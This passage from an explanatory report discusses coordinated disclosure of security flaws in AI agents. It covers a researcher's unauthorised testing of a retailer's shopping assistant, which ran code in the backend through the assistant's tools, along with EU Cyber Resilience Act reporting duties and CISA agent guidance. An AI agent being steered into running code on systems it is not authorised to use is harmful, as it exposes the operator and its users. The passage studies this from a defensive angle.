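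Rein reported the flaws to the retailer on 13 March, the day after it found them. It published its account on 16 July, 125 days later, and said the retailer still hadn't fixed the flaws. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

Much of Rein's conduct looks like good faith. Rein says it modified no production systems, saw no user data from outside its own session, and didn't deliberately disrupt the service. It reported quickly and waited longer than its 90-day deadline. But if its code ran in the retailer's backend, Rein ran it on another company's computers without permission, which is close to what computer-misuse laws forbid. Rein could have stopped once it had the list of tools, but the retailer might then have dismissed the report as theoretical, much as Anthropic asked Guan to show that his method could reach more sensitive data.

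Rein's purpose could also count against it. Under a definition like IBM's, the researcher must access the computer solely for good-faith testing. Rein intended its project to show that inspecting a model's inputs and outputs isn't enough, and it advised companies to monitor what their agents do as well. A commercial motive doesn't make research dishonest, but the retailer's lawyers could use it to argue that good-faith testing wasn't Rein's only purpose.

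Leaving out the retailer's name reduces Rein's legal risk and gives attackers less to work with. But shoppers can't tell whether they use the assistant, and outsiders can't check the claims. The flaws may not be limited to the retailer, because the assistant relied on a major cloud provider's AI search service. SecurityInfoWatch doesn't report whether Rein told that provider.

SRLabs also found a serious flaw in an assistant without being invited to test it, but the assistant's operator fixed it before publication. When a retailer doesn't act, reporting to a coordinator is probably the best option. If CERT/CC had accepted Rein's case on 13 March, its default disclosure deadline would have fallen on 27 April, and the retailer would have dealt with an organisation that had nothing to sell. But CERT/CC might have declined the case because the flaw seemed to affect only one company's service.

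### Legal duties since September 2026

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) write in *Get Ready* that companies' disclosure has so far been mainly voluntary. But since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

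Makers notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform, according to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Reporting Obligations*. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives time limits of 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and 14 days for a final report on a vulnerability. The duty also covers products already on the market before September, as Hogan Lovells points out. FLARE-AI can't file these notices for a maker, because it doesn't format reports for regulators.

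The duty doesn't apply to a flaw that no attacker has used. EchoLeak wouldn't have triggered it if Microsoft is right that no customers were affected, and Rein's findings wouldn't have either unless someone had exploited them. The duty is therefore little help to a researcher whose private report has gone unanswered.

Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to a hosted assistant depends largely on how people use the assistant. The Act covers hardware and software products and their "remote data processing". Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* explains that, under Article 3(2), remote processing is part of the product if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it, and if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The FAQ also reports the European Commission's view that standalone online services developed outside a manufacturer's responsibility are not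 products in themselves. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that software people download and install, such as a phone app, is a product.

An assistant that people use only through a website is therefore probably exempt. If its maker also offers it as a phone app, the app is probably covered, along with the maker's own servers that the app needs. Comet and Claude Code also look like products, because people install them. In the invented case, the shared model and the connector may fall outside each assistant's "remote data processing", because other companies designed and run them. These are interpretations of the rules, not settled law. The Commission adopted guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding.

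Services outside the Act may still have duties under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law that covers digital service providers, among others. A maker that offers the same assistant on a website and in an app could spend a lot of time working out which law applies to an incident, so preparing for both might be easier.

Longpre and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act also requires software manufacturers to adopt a process for coordinated disclosure. That requirement isn't in force yet, because the rest of the Act's rules for manufacturers apply only from 11 December 2027. IBF Solutions adds that a product placed on the market before then has to meet them only if its maker substantially modifies it. An agent's maker may replace the model and add connectors several times a year, and today's assistants may need a disclosure process only if such changes count as substantial modifications.

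In the United States, civilian government agencies and federal IT contractors must have disclosure policies. CISA's advice on disclosure is voluntary for most other makers.

CISA and its partners have also published guidance specifically on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The NSA (2026), a co-author, announced it on 30 April. The agencies recommend trying agents in a sandbox before production, then running regular penetration tests and red-team exercises that target agent behaviour. They also want regular outside reviews of systems with powerful privileges. They warn that current tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, and they ask organisations to share their results.

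The agencies say much less about handling reports from strangers. They encourage organisations to exchange threat information with AI developers, governments and trusted partners, but an independent researcher with a working attack may be none of these. A maker could follow all their advice on testing and still give that researcher nowhere to send a report, so it would also need CISA's separate guide to disclosure programmes. The agencies are stricter in their advice to users. They say organisations should give agents only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out access to most working mailboxes.
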